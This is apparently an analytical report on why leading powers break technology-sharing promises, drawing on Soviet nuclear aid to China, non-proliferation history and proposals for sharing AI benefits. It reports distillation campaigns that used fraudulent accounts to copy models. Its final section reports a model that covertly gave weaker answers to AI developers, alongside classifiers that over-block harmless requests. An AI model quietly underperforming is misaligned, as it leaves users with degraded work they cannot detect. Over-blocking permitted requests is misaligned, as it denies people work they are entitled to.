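In April 1958 the Soviet defence minister proposed building a radio station in China to communicate with submarines in the Pacific, with the Soviet Union paying 70% of the cost. China wanted the station but insisted on paying for it and owning it alone, and Moscow gave way, according to *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024).

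A worse dispute began in June, when China asked for help in building a navy. On 21 July the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, proposed a joint fleet instead, shared equally and based in ports along China's coast. Mao was furious and compared Yudin to Stalin. The next day he asked why the two countries should not run everything jointly, including agriculture and education. Khrushchev later claimed that Yudin had muddled his instructions. He flew to Beijing on 31 July, denied ever wanting a joint fleet, and offered to recall all the Soviet specialists in China because Mao had complained about some of them.

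Joint ownership would have given the Soviet Union some control over forces it was helping China build. After Mao rejected joint ownership, Khrushchev had to rely on China's judgment about how to use whatever he supplied.

He soon had reason to doubt that judgment. On 23 August, about three weeks after the talks in Beijing, China began shelling Jinmen, an island just off its coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan controlled. The United States backed the Nationalists, so the attack risked a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. China had not consulted the Soviets, who nevertheless issued two public statements extending their nuclear protection to China.

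Shen and Xia write that the shelling surprised Moscow, but Pantsov and Pivovarov describe an earlier warning. In July an American news agency had reported that China planned to attack Taiwan within days, and the Soviet foreign ministry suggested that Yudin advise Beijing against it. Khrushchev and Mikoyan asked that Yudin not be given this task too, because his talk with Mao about the navy would be difficult enough.

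During the crisis, Taiwanese aircraft fired new American Sidewinder missiles, and one landed in China without exploding. Soviet engineers wanted to examine it. China did not reply at first, then said its own experts were still studying it. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew an offer of materials on the R-12, a Soviet intermediate-range missile. When China handed over the Sidewinder months later, its heat-seeking sensor was missing. The Soviets suspected that China had either lost the sensor or kept it.

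### Delay before refusal

In April 1958 Khrushchev had assured Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that the Soviet Union would deliver the bomb model soon. Soviet officials then asked China to build a secure storeroom for it. When the storeroom was ready, they said it was not secure enough. China improved it until Soviet security specialists approved. When China asked about the model again in October, Moscow replied that it would deliver it but gave no order to send it.

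The model of the bomb may have been ready to ship. According to a Russian oral history, it and its technical documents sat under guard in two or three sealed railway wagons for about half a year. A deputy minister finally telephoned the party leadership to ask what to do with them.

The delay let Khrushchev avoid openly breaking the agreement while he waited to see whether relations with China would improve. After the Jinmen crisis, he and his minister for atomic weapons decided that they must reconsider giving China the model bomb. If relations did not improve, his view of when China should master atomic technology was "the later the better".

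The refusal came in the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), which the Soviet leadership approved on 20 June and a diplomat handed to Zhou six days later. The letter said that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were close to agreeing on a permanent ban on nuclear tests at their talks in Geneva, and that Western governments might wreck these efforts if they learned that China was receiving a sample weapon.

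The letter presented the decision as a postponement that would do China little harm. Soviet experts thought China needed at least two more years to produce material for a bomb, and it would not need the design before then. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would keep helping China build a nuclear industry. The two countries could decide what to do next once they knew the West's position.

The letter ended by assuring China that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp if war broke out. That protection depended on what Moscow decided during a war, whereas a bomb of its own would have let China deter an attack without asking anyone. China could have confirmed that the bomb model had arrived, but it could not test the promise of protection unless someone attacked. Mao had already resolved after visiting Stalin in 1950 not to depend on such protection. The Soviet government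 made the 1959 offer in the same letter in which it broke another promise.

At first the Soviet Union continued its other aid. In September 1959 Khrushchev approved sending six more specialists in defence technology. But after the two countries' leaders quarrelled that October, Soviet officials slowed deliveries of equipment and restricted what their experts could say. In July 1960 five specialists who were installing equipment at the uranium enrichment plant in Lanzhou went home. By 23 August every Soviet specialist had left China's nuclear industry. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues. Nine of the 30 nuclear projects the Soviet Union had agreed to help build were complete.

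### Why Khrushchev changed his mind

Shen and Xia infer Khrushchev's motives mainly from the order of events. Soviet offers improved after Mao had helped Khrushchev or when Khrushchev needed help, and they shrank after he had consolidated his position. By March 1958 he had removed his main rivals and become head of government as well as party leader.

Khrushchev's reaction to an earlier crisis supports their argument. China had also shelled Jinmen in September 1954, and the United States had threatened it with nuclear attack, yet Khrushchev offered Mao the research reactor a month later. When China shelled the island again in 1958, he withheld the bomb. The cases differ in that China had told Soviet leaders about its plans for Taiwan in July 1954, and a research reactor is much less dangerous to give away than a bomb. But Khrushchev was more willing to overlook the risk when he needed Mao.

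Khrushchev's security at home only partly explains the timing. A month after becoming head of government, he promised Zhou quick delivery of the model. On 29 September 1958, in the middle of the Jinmen crisis, the Soviet Union signed another agreement, which set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for individual nuclear projects. Shen and Xia think the shelling of Jinmen finally made him withdraw the promise. They argue that he had never much wanted to share nuclear secrets, and that by 1958 he was in a position to act on his doubts.

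Other historians put more weight on the doubts themselves. Victor Gobarev argued that a romantic belief in world revolution had led Khrushchev to help China, and that he stopped when he realised Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Roland Timerbaev thought Khrushchev feared that China would drag him into a conflict with the West.

Khrushchev found Mao alarming, but he had been alarmed before and had not cut aid. In November 1957 Mao told a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of mankind, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. The remark shocked Khrushchev, yet nuclear aid continued smoothly for most of the following year. The evidence fits two explanations. Khrushchev may have dismissed the speech as talk and taken the shelling more seriously. He may also have felt less free to react in 1957.

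Moscow did also want a deal with Washington, but it already wanted one when it promised China the bomb. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban at the United Nations in January 1957, nine months before it made China that offer. On 4 April 1958 Khrushchev wrote to Zhou that a ban would become harder to agree on once more countries had nuclear weapons. Less than three weeks later, he sent his assurance about the bomb model. By June 1959 a treaty looked much closer, so a leak would have done more damage. That helps to explain the date of the letter, but not the complaints about the storeroom or why Moscow later recalled the experts it had promised to leave in place.

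Soviet leaders were already cautious before the shelling. Pantsov and Pivovarov found that on 30 June 1958 the leadership confirmed instructions barring the defence ministry from showing working models of atomic weapons to a Chinese military delegation. These instructions limited one set of talks and did not cancel the promised teaching model, but they suggest that the crisis strengthened an existing reluctance.

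In the two-period model's terms, Khrushchev had less to lose by reneging once he no longer needed Mao. Keeping the promise had also become riskier, since it might arm a reckless ally and spoil a treaty. Both changes happened within about two years, so this case cannot show whether either alone would have been enough to make him renege.

China could still withhold diplomatic support. It had publicly backed the Soviet proposal for a test ban in December 1957, while it was receiving Soviet aid. In October 1960, less than two months after the last Soviet nuclear specialists had left, its foreign ministry rejected Khrushchev's plan for complete disarmament, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. Losing Chinese support hurt Moscow, but the prospect of losing it had not been enough to make Khrushchev deliver the bomb.

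The Soviet Union also lost leverage. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at its embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal a blunder because it came too late to stop China from building a bomb and left Moscow with no influence over the programme.

### China builds the bomb anyway

In July 1959 Zhou told officials that China would start from the beginning and spend eight years developing the bomb by itself. The project was named 596 after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959. Nie was angry at the Soviet restrictions but thought the pressure might help Chinese science. In July 1960 he advised the leadership to keep asking, without pressing, for what the Soviet Union owed under its agreements, and to record whatever it failed to provide.

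China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, with a force of 22 kilotons, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). The enriched uranium came from the plant at Lanzhou, which had produced its first supply in January. The Soviets had therefore been right in their letter that China would not have the material for a bomb within two years, though the departure of the engineers installing the plant's equipment probably delayed production.

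Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without Soviet aid. This is plausible because the aid covered every stage from uranium mining to the test site, and no other country would have provided so much. Soviet scientists had also explained the principles of a bomb in their lectures, though the Soviet Union never sent the model. But Chinese engineers had to solve many of the hardest problems themselves. For example, Soviet help with enrichment did not include the most advanced technology, such as the barrier that separates lighter uranium from heavier uranium.

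China had other sources of knowledge. Several of its leading physicists had studied in Europe or the United States. The Nuclear Museum reports that Qian Sanqiang, one of the programme's leaders, spent the summer of 1959 in East Germany going over the design of an American plutonium bomb with Klaus Fuchs, the spy whose exposure in 1950 had ended Britain's hopes of a joint programme.

It is unclear how long the Soviet withdrawal delayed the bomb. Many projects stopped or had to start again, and nine closed completely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. But the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to transform the economy, was also disrupting research, and it caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. By 1961 some officials doubted whether China should continue with the bomb at all.

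Mao insisted on continuing the bomb program. In July 1960 he had told colleagues that Soviet help with advanced technology would have been a hard debt to repay. The Soviet refusal may have strengthened his determination, as Shen and Xia suggest, but he already wanted an independent Chinese bomb before the first Soviet reactor arrived.

### The two reversals compared

| | United States and Britain, 1946 | Soviet Union and China, 1959 |
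|---|---|---|
| Promise | Full atomic collaboration after the war, for military and commercial purposes | A sample bomb with blueprints, missiles, and help in building a nuclear industry |
| Partner's contribution | Early research, scientists and cooperation over uranium | Political support for Khrushchev and for Soviet diplomacy |
| What ended the need | The bomb worked and the war was over | Khrushchev had defeated his rivals at home |
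| Stated reason | The wartime agreement did not cover help with post-war plants; later, the Atomic Energy Act | A leak could wreck the test-ban talks |
| Partner's response | Built its own bomb and used uranium to reopen talks | Built its own bomb and stopped backing Soviet disarmament proposals |
| Years from refusal to partner's first test | About 6.5 | About 5.3 |

In both cases the stronger country received the help it wanted from its partner, then refused to deliver what the partner most wanted after that help had lost much of its value. Each stronger country could also give an at least partly true reason for refusing that had nothing to do with its reduced need, so its partner would have found it hard to prove bad faith.

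China received far more than Britain before the refusal. One likely reason is that Khrushchev needed Mao's support repeatedly between 1954 and 1958 and had to keep giving something in return, whereas Britain had made most of its contribution before the war ended. This fits the repeated game, in which a leader rewards its partner for as long as it expects to need more help. When the Soviet Union recalled its engineers, it could not take back the training it had given or the reactor it had built.

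Both cases appear here because the promise failed, so they cannot show how often such promises fail. They are also weak evidence that falling need was the cause. Suppose the stronger country's need for its partner falls in 80% of these arrangements, whether or not it keeps its promise. Two broken promises chosen at random would then both involve falling need 64% of the time, even though need made no difference. A proper test would also include promises that the stronger country kept after it no longer needed its partner, and promises it broke while it still needed help.

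Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was a hegemon, since each had the other as a rival. As in the American case, the rivalry itself gave Moscow a reason to withhold the bomb, because Khrushchev wanted a treaty with Washington. The two cases show that a promise can fail long before a country becomes a hegemon, but they don't show how a hegemon would behave.

Both promises also involved knowledge that would help the partner make nuclear weapons, so the cases are a poor guide to promises of money, medicine or electricity.

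## Giving the benefits without the capability

A leader in AI could send its partners money, electricity, or medicines designed by its AI systems, while keeping the means of building those systems to itself. If that worked, the leader could keep its promise to share benefits without worrying about relative gains.

Whether it works depends on how easily a recipient can turn each benefit into AI capability of its own. The table ranks the options from hardest to easiest to convert.

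| Benefit | Main route to AI capability | What the leader can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and other finished goods | They free money in the recipient's budget | Stop deliveries |
| Cash | It buys chips, electricity and researchers, if someone will sell them | Stop payments |
| Hosted access to a model | The recipient trains its own model on the answers | End access at once |
| Computing power | The recipient trains models of its own | End access to a cloud service, but not to chips it has delivered |
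| Model weights | The recipient runs, alters and builds on the model | Withhold the next version |
| Training methods | The recipient builds new models and improves the methods | Withhold later discoveries |

The order assumes a partner that lacks most of what it needs to build advanced AI, and it can change for a country that lacks only one thing. Dennis and colleagues point out that data and algorithms are of little use without computing power and skilled people. A country with large data centres might want training methods more than anything else on the list, even though they would be nearly useless to a country without data centres.

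### How a gift turns into capability

Even free medicine can help a government pay for a data centre. If a government spends $5 billion a year on medicines and the leader starts supplying them free, the government can spend that money on chips instead. The gift frees no money if the government could never have afforded the medicines, so a leader worried about this should give things that its partner would otherwise go without. Electricity is a riskier gift than medicine because data centres run on it.

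Cash is more flexible. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power for training GPT-4 cost $78 million, and that a single training run may cost a leading developer $1 billion by 2027. A partner that received $20 billion a year could pay for such a run with 5% of the money. A ban on spending the gift on AI would achieve little, since the partner could spend the gift on schools and its old school budget on AI.

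The leader can still control what the cash buys. Making advanced chips depends on a few companies, such as Nvidia, which designs them, and the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Export controls can therefore keep even a rich partner from buying the chips it wants. These controls make cash safer for the leader to give but less valuable to a partner that wanted chips.

A leader that rents out computing power through the cloud keeps more control than one that exports chips. It can adjust or withdraw the service, and the cloud provider can check whether a customer seems to be training a dangerous model. These checks don't cover chips in the partner's own country unless the chips contain the kind of secured hardware that Aarne and Petrie propose.

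Model weights and training methods are the hardest to control. Once they have spread widely, nobody can recall them in practice. A partner with the weights can also query the model as often as it likes without the owner seeing the queries.

### Learning from another model's answers

Hosted access keeps the model on the leader's computers, but a customer can still save the model's answers and train its own model on them. Chinese companies already use this method, called distillation, to keep up with American developers.

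In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. That month OpenAI also complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning. These counts come from the companies' own records, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the developers they accused.

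Copying on this scale is cheap. Dennis and colleagues give a price of $18 for sending Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, a million tokens (fragments of words) and receiving a million back. At that price, if each of the 16 million exchanges had 1,000 tokens in each direction, all of them together would cost $288,000, less than half a percent of the estimate for GPT-4.

In January 2025, DeepSeek measured how much capability a small model can gain from training on a larger model's output. Its large R1 model solved 79.8% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. A much smaller model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped produce. Training on those examples closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the small model and R1.

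This is probably close to the best case for a copier. DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning, which American companies usually hide from customers, and competition mathematics may be easier to copy than the ability to run a long research project. IFP's estimate, which is less certain but covers AI capability as a whole, implies that distillation is worth six or seven months to Chinese companies.

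A copier still needs its own chips, and it learns only what the leader's released models can do. If the leader cut off access, the copier would keep what it had learned but lose its source of improvements. The table therefore lists hosted access as harder to convert than computing power or model weights, although it is much less safe than it looks.

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so the companies it accused had to disguise themselves to use it. A partner with a right to hosted access could ask its questions openly. The leader could limit how many questions the partner asks, or offer only a system built for one task, such as reading X-rays, but either restriction would give the partner less of the benefit.

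### The bargain over nuclear energy

Governments have tried to share the benefits of a technology while a few of them reserved its most dangerous use for themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article 4 recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on countries that have it to help the others.

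Article 5 came even closer to giving the benefits without the capability. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The article promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions at low cost, while the nuclear powers kept the explosive devices. Interest in the idea faded, and no country received an explosion under the article. A partner that accepts a promise of one particular product risks the product turning out to be worthless.

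Stafford and Trager use the treaty as a precedent for trading technology for restraint. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, and they think civilian aid was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without them. Alliances also helped, because a country under a nuclear power's protection had less need for a bomb.

India, which never joined the treaty, showed how civilian aid could fail. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. The reactor burned natural uranium, which India could make into fuel itself, and Indian engineers built a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful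 nuclear explosion. Canada stopped its nuclear aid but could not take back the reactor, which ran until 2010.

### Whether civilian aid spread the bomb

Researchers disagree about how often peaceful nuclear aid leads to weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build bombs, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

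Four scholars responded to the article the next year in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Kroenig, had studied a narrower kind of help in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). His research links the spread of nuclear weapons to sensitive assistance such as bomb designs.

If sensitive assistance causes most of the danger, the leading AI power can withhold a short list of items and share the rest. If Fuhrmann is right, almost anything that builds skill in the technology carries some risk. But his correlation is hard to interpret, because a country that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign agreements for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

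Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked only at countries that were using or building nuclear reactors to generate electricity. He calculated how likely a country was to start a weapons programme in any one year between 1954 and 2000.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance with a programme | Yearly chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
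| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

By the broader definition, these rates would give a country with an energy programme about a 10% chance of starting work on a bomb over 20 years, compared with 4% for a country without one. But the 0.51% rate is based on only four weapons programmes in 780 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Without Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, the difference is no longer close to statistical significance.

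Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After allowing for this, Miller finds that an energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, though this increase could easily be due to chance. On the figures above, a 40% increase in the odds would raise the 20-year risk from 4% to between 5% and 6%. An industrial base multiplies the odds by more than seven.

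Energy programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Of the countries that tried from 1954 onwards, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. Miller acknowledges that such small numbers make a real effect hard to detect. If he counts North Korea as having an energy programme, the success rates become 50% with a programme and about 29% without.

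Miller's and Fuhrmann's results can both be right because they measure different kinds of help. Miller leaves out research reactors, such as the one that produced India's plutonium. Iran also used fuel from a research reactor in secret plutonium experiments between 1988 and 1992, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

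Together, the studies suggest that help with nuclear research is riskier than help with nuclear power. In AI, the nearest equivalent to a research reactor is computing power for training models, or a place for the partner's scientists in the leader's laboratories. Hosted access is more like a power station that runs on imported fuel.

### Why the safest benefits are the easiest to stop

Dependence on suppliers may have made power reactors fairly safe to share. Miller argues that a nuclear energy programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Most power reactors need enriched uranium. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that started work on a bomb could lose its fuel supply.

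Suppliers understood this early. A 1957 US government report said that leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would help the United States win acceptance for safeguards, and the Soviet Union used fuel supplies to control its clients' nuclear programmes. In the 1970s the United States also worked to block or restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. This technology would have let the buyers make their own bomb material, and could also have made them less dependent on foreign fuel.

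India saw the disadvantage of such dependence at Tarapur, near Mumbai, where an American company built two power reactors. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply their enriched uranium for 30 years. In 1978 Congress made nuclear exports conditional on the recipient opening all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and American deliveries ended about a decade early. France took over the supply. Tarapur gave India less help towards a bomb than CIRUS did, but it depended on fuel that the United States could stop supplying.

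An AI leader faces the same dilemma. It can safely give benefits that it can cut off, because it can stop if the partner becomes threatening. But it can also stop because it has won and would rather keep the money. A partner could rely only on benefits that the leader cannot take back, such as model weights and training methods, but these could also strengthen a challenger.

Revocable benefits can even leave a partner weaker than before. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a country depends on foreign AI, the leader could threaten to withdraw it unless the country changes its policies. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, likewise write that sharing may mirror dependency. In the two-period model, dependence lowers P, what the leader loses by reneging, because a partner that relies on the leader's systems has more to lose from a dispute. The leader can break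 one promise and threaten to withdraw something else if the partner retaliates.

Finished goods have the same weakness, even when the supplier means the recipient no harm. In March 2021 India, a major producer of Covid-19 vaccines, largely stopped exporting them when infections surged at home. COVAX, the international programme that supplied poorer countries, had counted on Indian doses and waited months for deliveries to resume. A leader that shares medicines could also put its own citizens first in an emergency, when its partners would need the medicines most.

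Wiaterek and Snoeij find a similar pattern in disease research. Poorer countries provide genetic material that scientists elsewhere use to develop products for pandemics, but they usually do not receive the benefits. Like Britain in the 1940s, they contribute first and then depend on others' willingness to share the result.

### Gifts that last

One partial solution is to replace yearly deliveries with a single gift. Suppose a leader promises benefits worth 10 a year, starting now, and the partner values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's. The promise is worth 100 if the leader never stops. If there is a 10% chance each year that the leader stops for good, the promise is worth about 53, and if the chance is 50%, about 18. A partner that sees a 10% risk should therefore prefer a single gift worth 60, which might also cost the leader less than keeping its promise.

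The gift should last for decades and be of little use for building AI. Hospitals, water systems and roads meet both conditions. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure, because about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Internet cables would help a partner build data centres, but the partner would still need chips to challenge the leader. Equipment that needs the leader's spare parts or software would be a less secure gift, since the leader could stop maintaining it.

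Published discoveries may be the best gift of this kind. If an AI system finds a new drug or a hardier crop, the leader can publish the formula or release the seeds. Nobody can then withdraw the discovery, and it reveals little about how to build the system that made it. The leader gives up only the profit it could have made from exclusive rights. But the partner would still need factories to make the drug, and the leader would have good reason to keep some biological discoveries secret. Publishing one discovery also does not oblige the leader to publish the next.

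The main limit on lasting gifts is timing. Before the leader wins, it can give only what it already has, and most of the wealth and discoveries it promises to share do not exist yet. After it wins, it can withhold a lasting gift as easily as any other.

### Who would enforce a share in the profits

A leader can give its partners a claim on future wealth now, in the form of shares in its AI companies. Dennis and colleagues describe a version in which a group of governments buys shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends internationally. A 1% stake in a company worth $500 billion costs $5 billion. If the company's value rises twentyfold and it issues no new shares to others, the stake is worth $100 billion.

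Shares have an advantage over a treaty because the leader's own courts protect them. A foreign shareholder can sue in those courts if the company cheats it, which a state with only a diplomatic promise cannot do. The leader's citizens and pension funds would also own the same kind of shares, so a government that seized the company would hurt its own voters.

But the government that made the promise also controls the law. Governments can block one foreign owner's assets without affecting anyone else's, as the United States and its allies did in 2022 when they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion was an extreme provocation, and a partner that had kept its side of a deal could expect better treatment. Still, Congress could block a partner's assets by statute, just as it restricted access to atomic information in 1946.

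The partner could also lose income from its shares without anyone taking them. The leader could raise taxes on dividends paid abroad, or move the most valuable AI work into a government project that has no shareholders. The company might reinvest its profits for decades and pay no dividends. A court might find nothing illegal in any of these cases.

Keeping the shares in a third country would protect the ownership records but not the profits, which the company would still earn under the leader's laws. The partners could spread the risk by also buying shares in companies outside the leader's territory, such as makers of chips and chip-making machines. They could also threaten to tax or exclude the leader's AI companies if the leader stopped the dividends. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India may have this kind of leverage because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. The threat would work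 only while the companies still needed foreign customers.

Dividends also bring back the conversion problem, because a government can spend them on chips. A fund could reduce this risk by paying people directly. If it sent $20 billion a year to households and their government taxed 20% of it, the government would have $4 billion to spend on AI instead of $20 billion. The leader would have less to fear, and households would keep most of the money.

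A stake of this kind could survive if the leader lost interest in its partners but still obeyed its own courts and left its property laws alone. It would give little protection against a government willing to change those laws, because the partners would have no higher court to appeal to.

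## Keeping the promise in name only

A leader that no longer wants to share can deliver something that fits the wording of its promise while withholding most of what its partner expected. This hollow compliance is safer for the leader than seizing the partner's assets or announcing that the deal is off, because the partner may not notice or may be unable to prove anything.

A leader may keep its promise in name only, even when the promise passes the test in the two-period model. Suppose the leader owes its partner 200 and would lose 250 by refusing to pay, so the model predicts that it will pay. But suppose it could instead hand over a substitute that costs it 40, with a 30% chance that the partner notices and imposes the full penalty. The substitute would then cost the leader 115 on average (40 plus 30% of 250), so the leader would prefer it to paying 200. The partner would have to notice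 at least 64% of the time to make the leader deliver what it owes. Even a partner that noticed might do nothing, for fear of losing the substitute too.

### Four ways to deliver less

| What the partner gets | What the leader saves | What the partner can observe |
|---|---|---|
| An older or weaker model | Its lead, and the cost of running its best model for others | How good the model is, but not how far it trails the leader's own |
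| A model without certain abilities | The abilities that matter most for power | Open refusals, but not answers that the leader has quietly made worse |
| Access with limits on volume or use | Computing power | The limit, but not whether a shortage really requires it |
| Access that the leader can end | Nothing at first, but it keeps a threat | Nothing wrong until the access ends |

Giving a partner an older model instead of the newest one works best when the leader is far ahead, because last year's system may still be the best the partner has ever used. Similarly, the Soviet Union sent China a type of missile that its own army had retired, while it stalled on sharing the atomic bomb.

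Removing abilities is more precise. The leader can supply a model that teaches and diagnoses illness but will not help with hacking, weapons or AI research.

Volume limits can make a generous-sounding promise nearly worthless. A billion tokens a day for a country of 50 million people comes to 20 tokens each, or about 15 words.

Access that the leader can end may be the hardest form to object to, because the partner receives everything it was promised and tests will show no fault. The partner loses out later, if the leader exploits the partner's dependence.

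### What a partner can test

A partner can test the model it receives but not the models the leader keeps. If the leader promises "our best system", the partner has nothing to compare its copy with. The leader may have a better model that it has never announced, and the partner could rule this out only by inspecting the leader's data centres.

A promise of a specific score on a specific test is far easier to check. Suppose the leader promises a model that solves 80% of a given kind of task. If the partner tests it on 400 such tasks, luck will rarely move the score by more than about five percentage points, so a model that can solve only 70% will score noticeably below the promised 80%.

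The leader could still train a mediocre model to do well on that one test. The partner can prevent this by writing new tasks and keeping them secret until the model arrives, though the two sides may then argue about whether the new tasks are harder than the old ones. With hosted access, the partner also has to keep testing, because the leader can replace the model at any time. It should mix its test questions with ordinary requests so that the leader cannot recognise them. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution properly only during the test.

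A fixed score also loses value as AI improves. Epoch AI found that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so if a promise were fixed at today's top score, the partner could soon download a model that was just as good. After that, the leader would save the partner only the cost of running the model.

The two sides could instead agree on a score that rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the recent rate of progress. But if progress doubled to 28 points a year, the partner would be 42 points behind after three years, or a year and a half of progress at the new pace. Progress is most likely to accelerate if AI starts speeding up AI research, which is also how a leader might become dominant. If progress slowed instead, the leader might owe its partner a model that nobody knew how to build.

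Alternatively, the leader could promise its partner whatever the leader's own citizens can buy, on the same day and at the same price. The partner could check this by asking someone in the leader's country to open an account. The promise would not cover models the leader reserves for its armed forces or a few chosen companies.

A partner with advanced laboratories of its own can also check the leader's compliance by estimating what the leader should be able to build. The partner loses this ability as it falls behind, so a growing lead makes it easier for the leader to hide that it is keeping its promise in name only.

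### Civilian GPS and Europe's alternative

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an American military system that anyone can use for free. Until 2000, under a policy called Selective Availability, the United States deliberately made the public signal less accurate and kept the better signal for its own forces and those of approved allies. It did this openly, so it broke no promise, but the effect was the same as sharing a product with a key ability removed.

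On 1 May 2000, President Clinton announced that the United States would stop degrading GPS signals that night, making civilian positions up to ten times more accurate (*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000). Cole (2000), in *Electronic Weapons*, reported that accuracy improved from within 100 metres to within 12 metres more than 95% of the time. Rescuers could now tell which side of a motorway a caller was on.

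Users of the degraded GPS signal had an advantage that users of a degraded AI model lack. They could see how wrong the signal was by standing on a spot whose position surveyors had already measured. They could also correct the error, with help from the same government that had degraded the signal. The US Coast Guard measured the error at known points and broadcast corrections, which brought the accuracy to between one and three metres, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on the official GPS website.

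Clinton said that ending the policy would have minimal impact on national security, partly because the armed forces had shown that they could deny GPS to a single region. The United States stopped giving civilians a less accurate signal once it had a better way to cut users off.

Europe went ahead with its own system anyway. The European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999, while the United States was still degrading the public signal, and EU transport ministers approved its development in March 2002, almost two years after the signal had improved. They wanted work for European industry as well as independence from American control. The better signal did not change their minds, and the United States could still switch GPS off. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, almost 18 years after the proposal and at a cost of roughly €10 billion.

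Britain contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, but it lost guaranteed access to the system's encrypted signal for governments by leaving the EU.

### Fighters for export

Arms sellers have offered buyers both weaker versions of their weapons and support they could later withdraw. In the late 1970s President Carter restricted American arms exports, and the makers of the F-16 fighter produced an export version, the F-16/79, with an older engine. It had about 18,000 pounds of thrust, compared with nearly 24,000 for the standard aircraft. Buyers could see the difference, and no country bought it. After the Reagan administration relaxed the policy, several bought the standard F-16.

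Foreign operators of the F-35, a newer American fighter, still depend on the United States after delivery for spare parts, software updates and much of the data that helps the aircraft recognise enemy radar. Turkey helped to build the F-35 and planned to buy 100. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and kept the aircraft it had already paid for. Turkey's government said it had spent about $1.4 billion.

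In March 2025, when some European politicians feared that Washington could ground their F-35s, the Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch". Even if there is no such switch, an air force's F-35s would become less useful every month without parts and updates.

### One AI model in two versions

AI companies in 2026 were selling access, not repaying partners for help in a race, so they did not breach a sharing agreement by holding things back. But their products show that all four forms are already technically routine.

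On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, to use in defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations and block requests that might help a hacker. The company gave them a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch, so that they blocked many requests that were probably harmless.

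OpenAI had a similar arrangement in its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity firms. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes two tiers, a lower one with general models adapted for defence and a higher one with a model that refuses fewer risky tasks. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave vetted Daybreak participants access first because of the model's hacking ability.

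Customers could see most of these limits. If Fable 5 blocked a question about hacking or biology, it told the user and passed the question to a weaker model. But at launch Anthropic also limited the help Fable 5 gave to people building frontier AI models, and these limits were invisible. The model still answered, but less effectively. Willison writes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic had disclosed the practice in its technical report on the model. Customers could therefore learn that such limits existed, but not which of their answers were affected.

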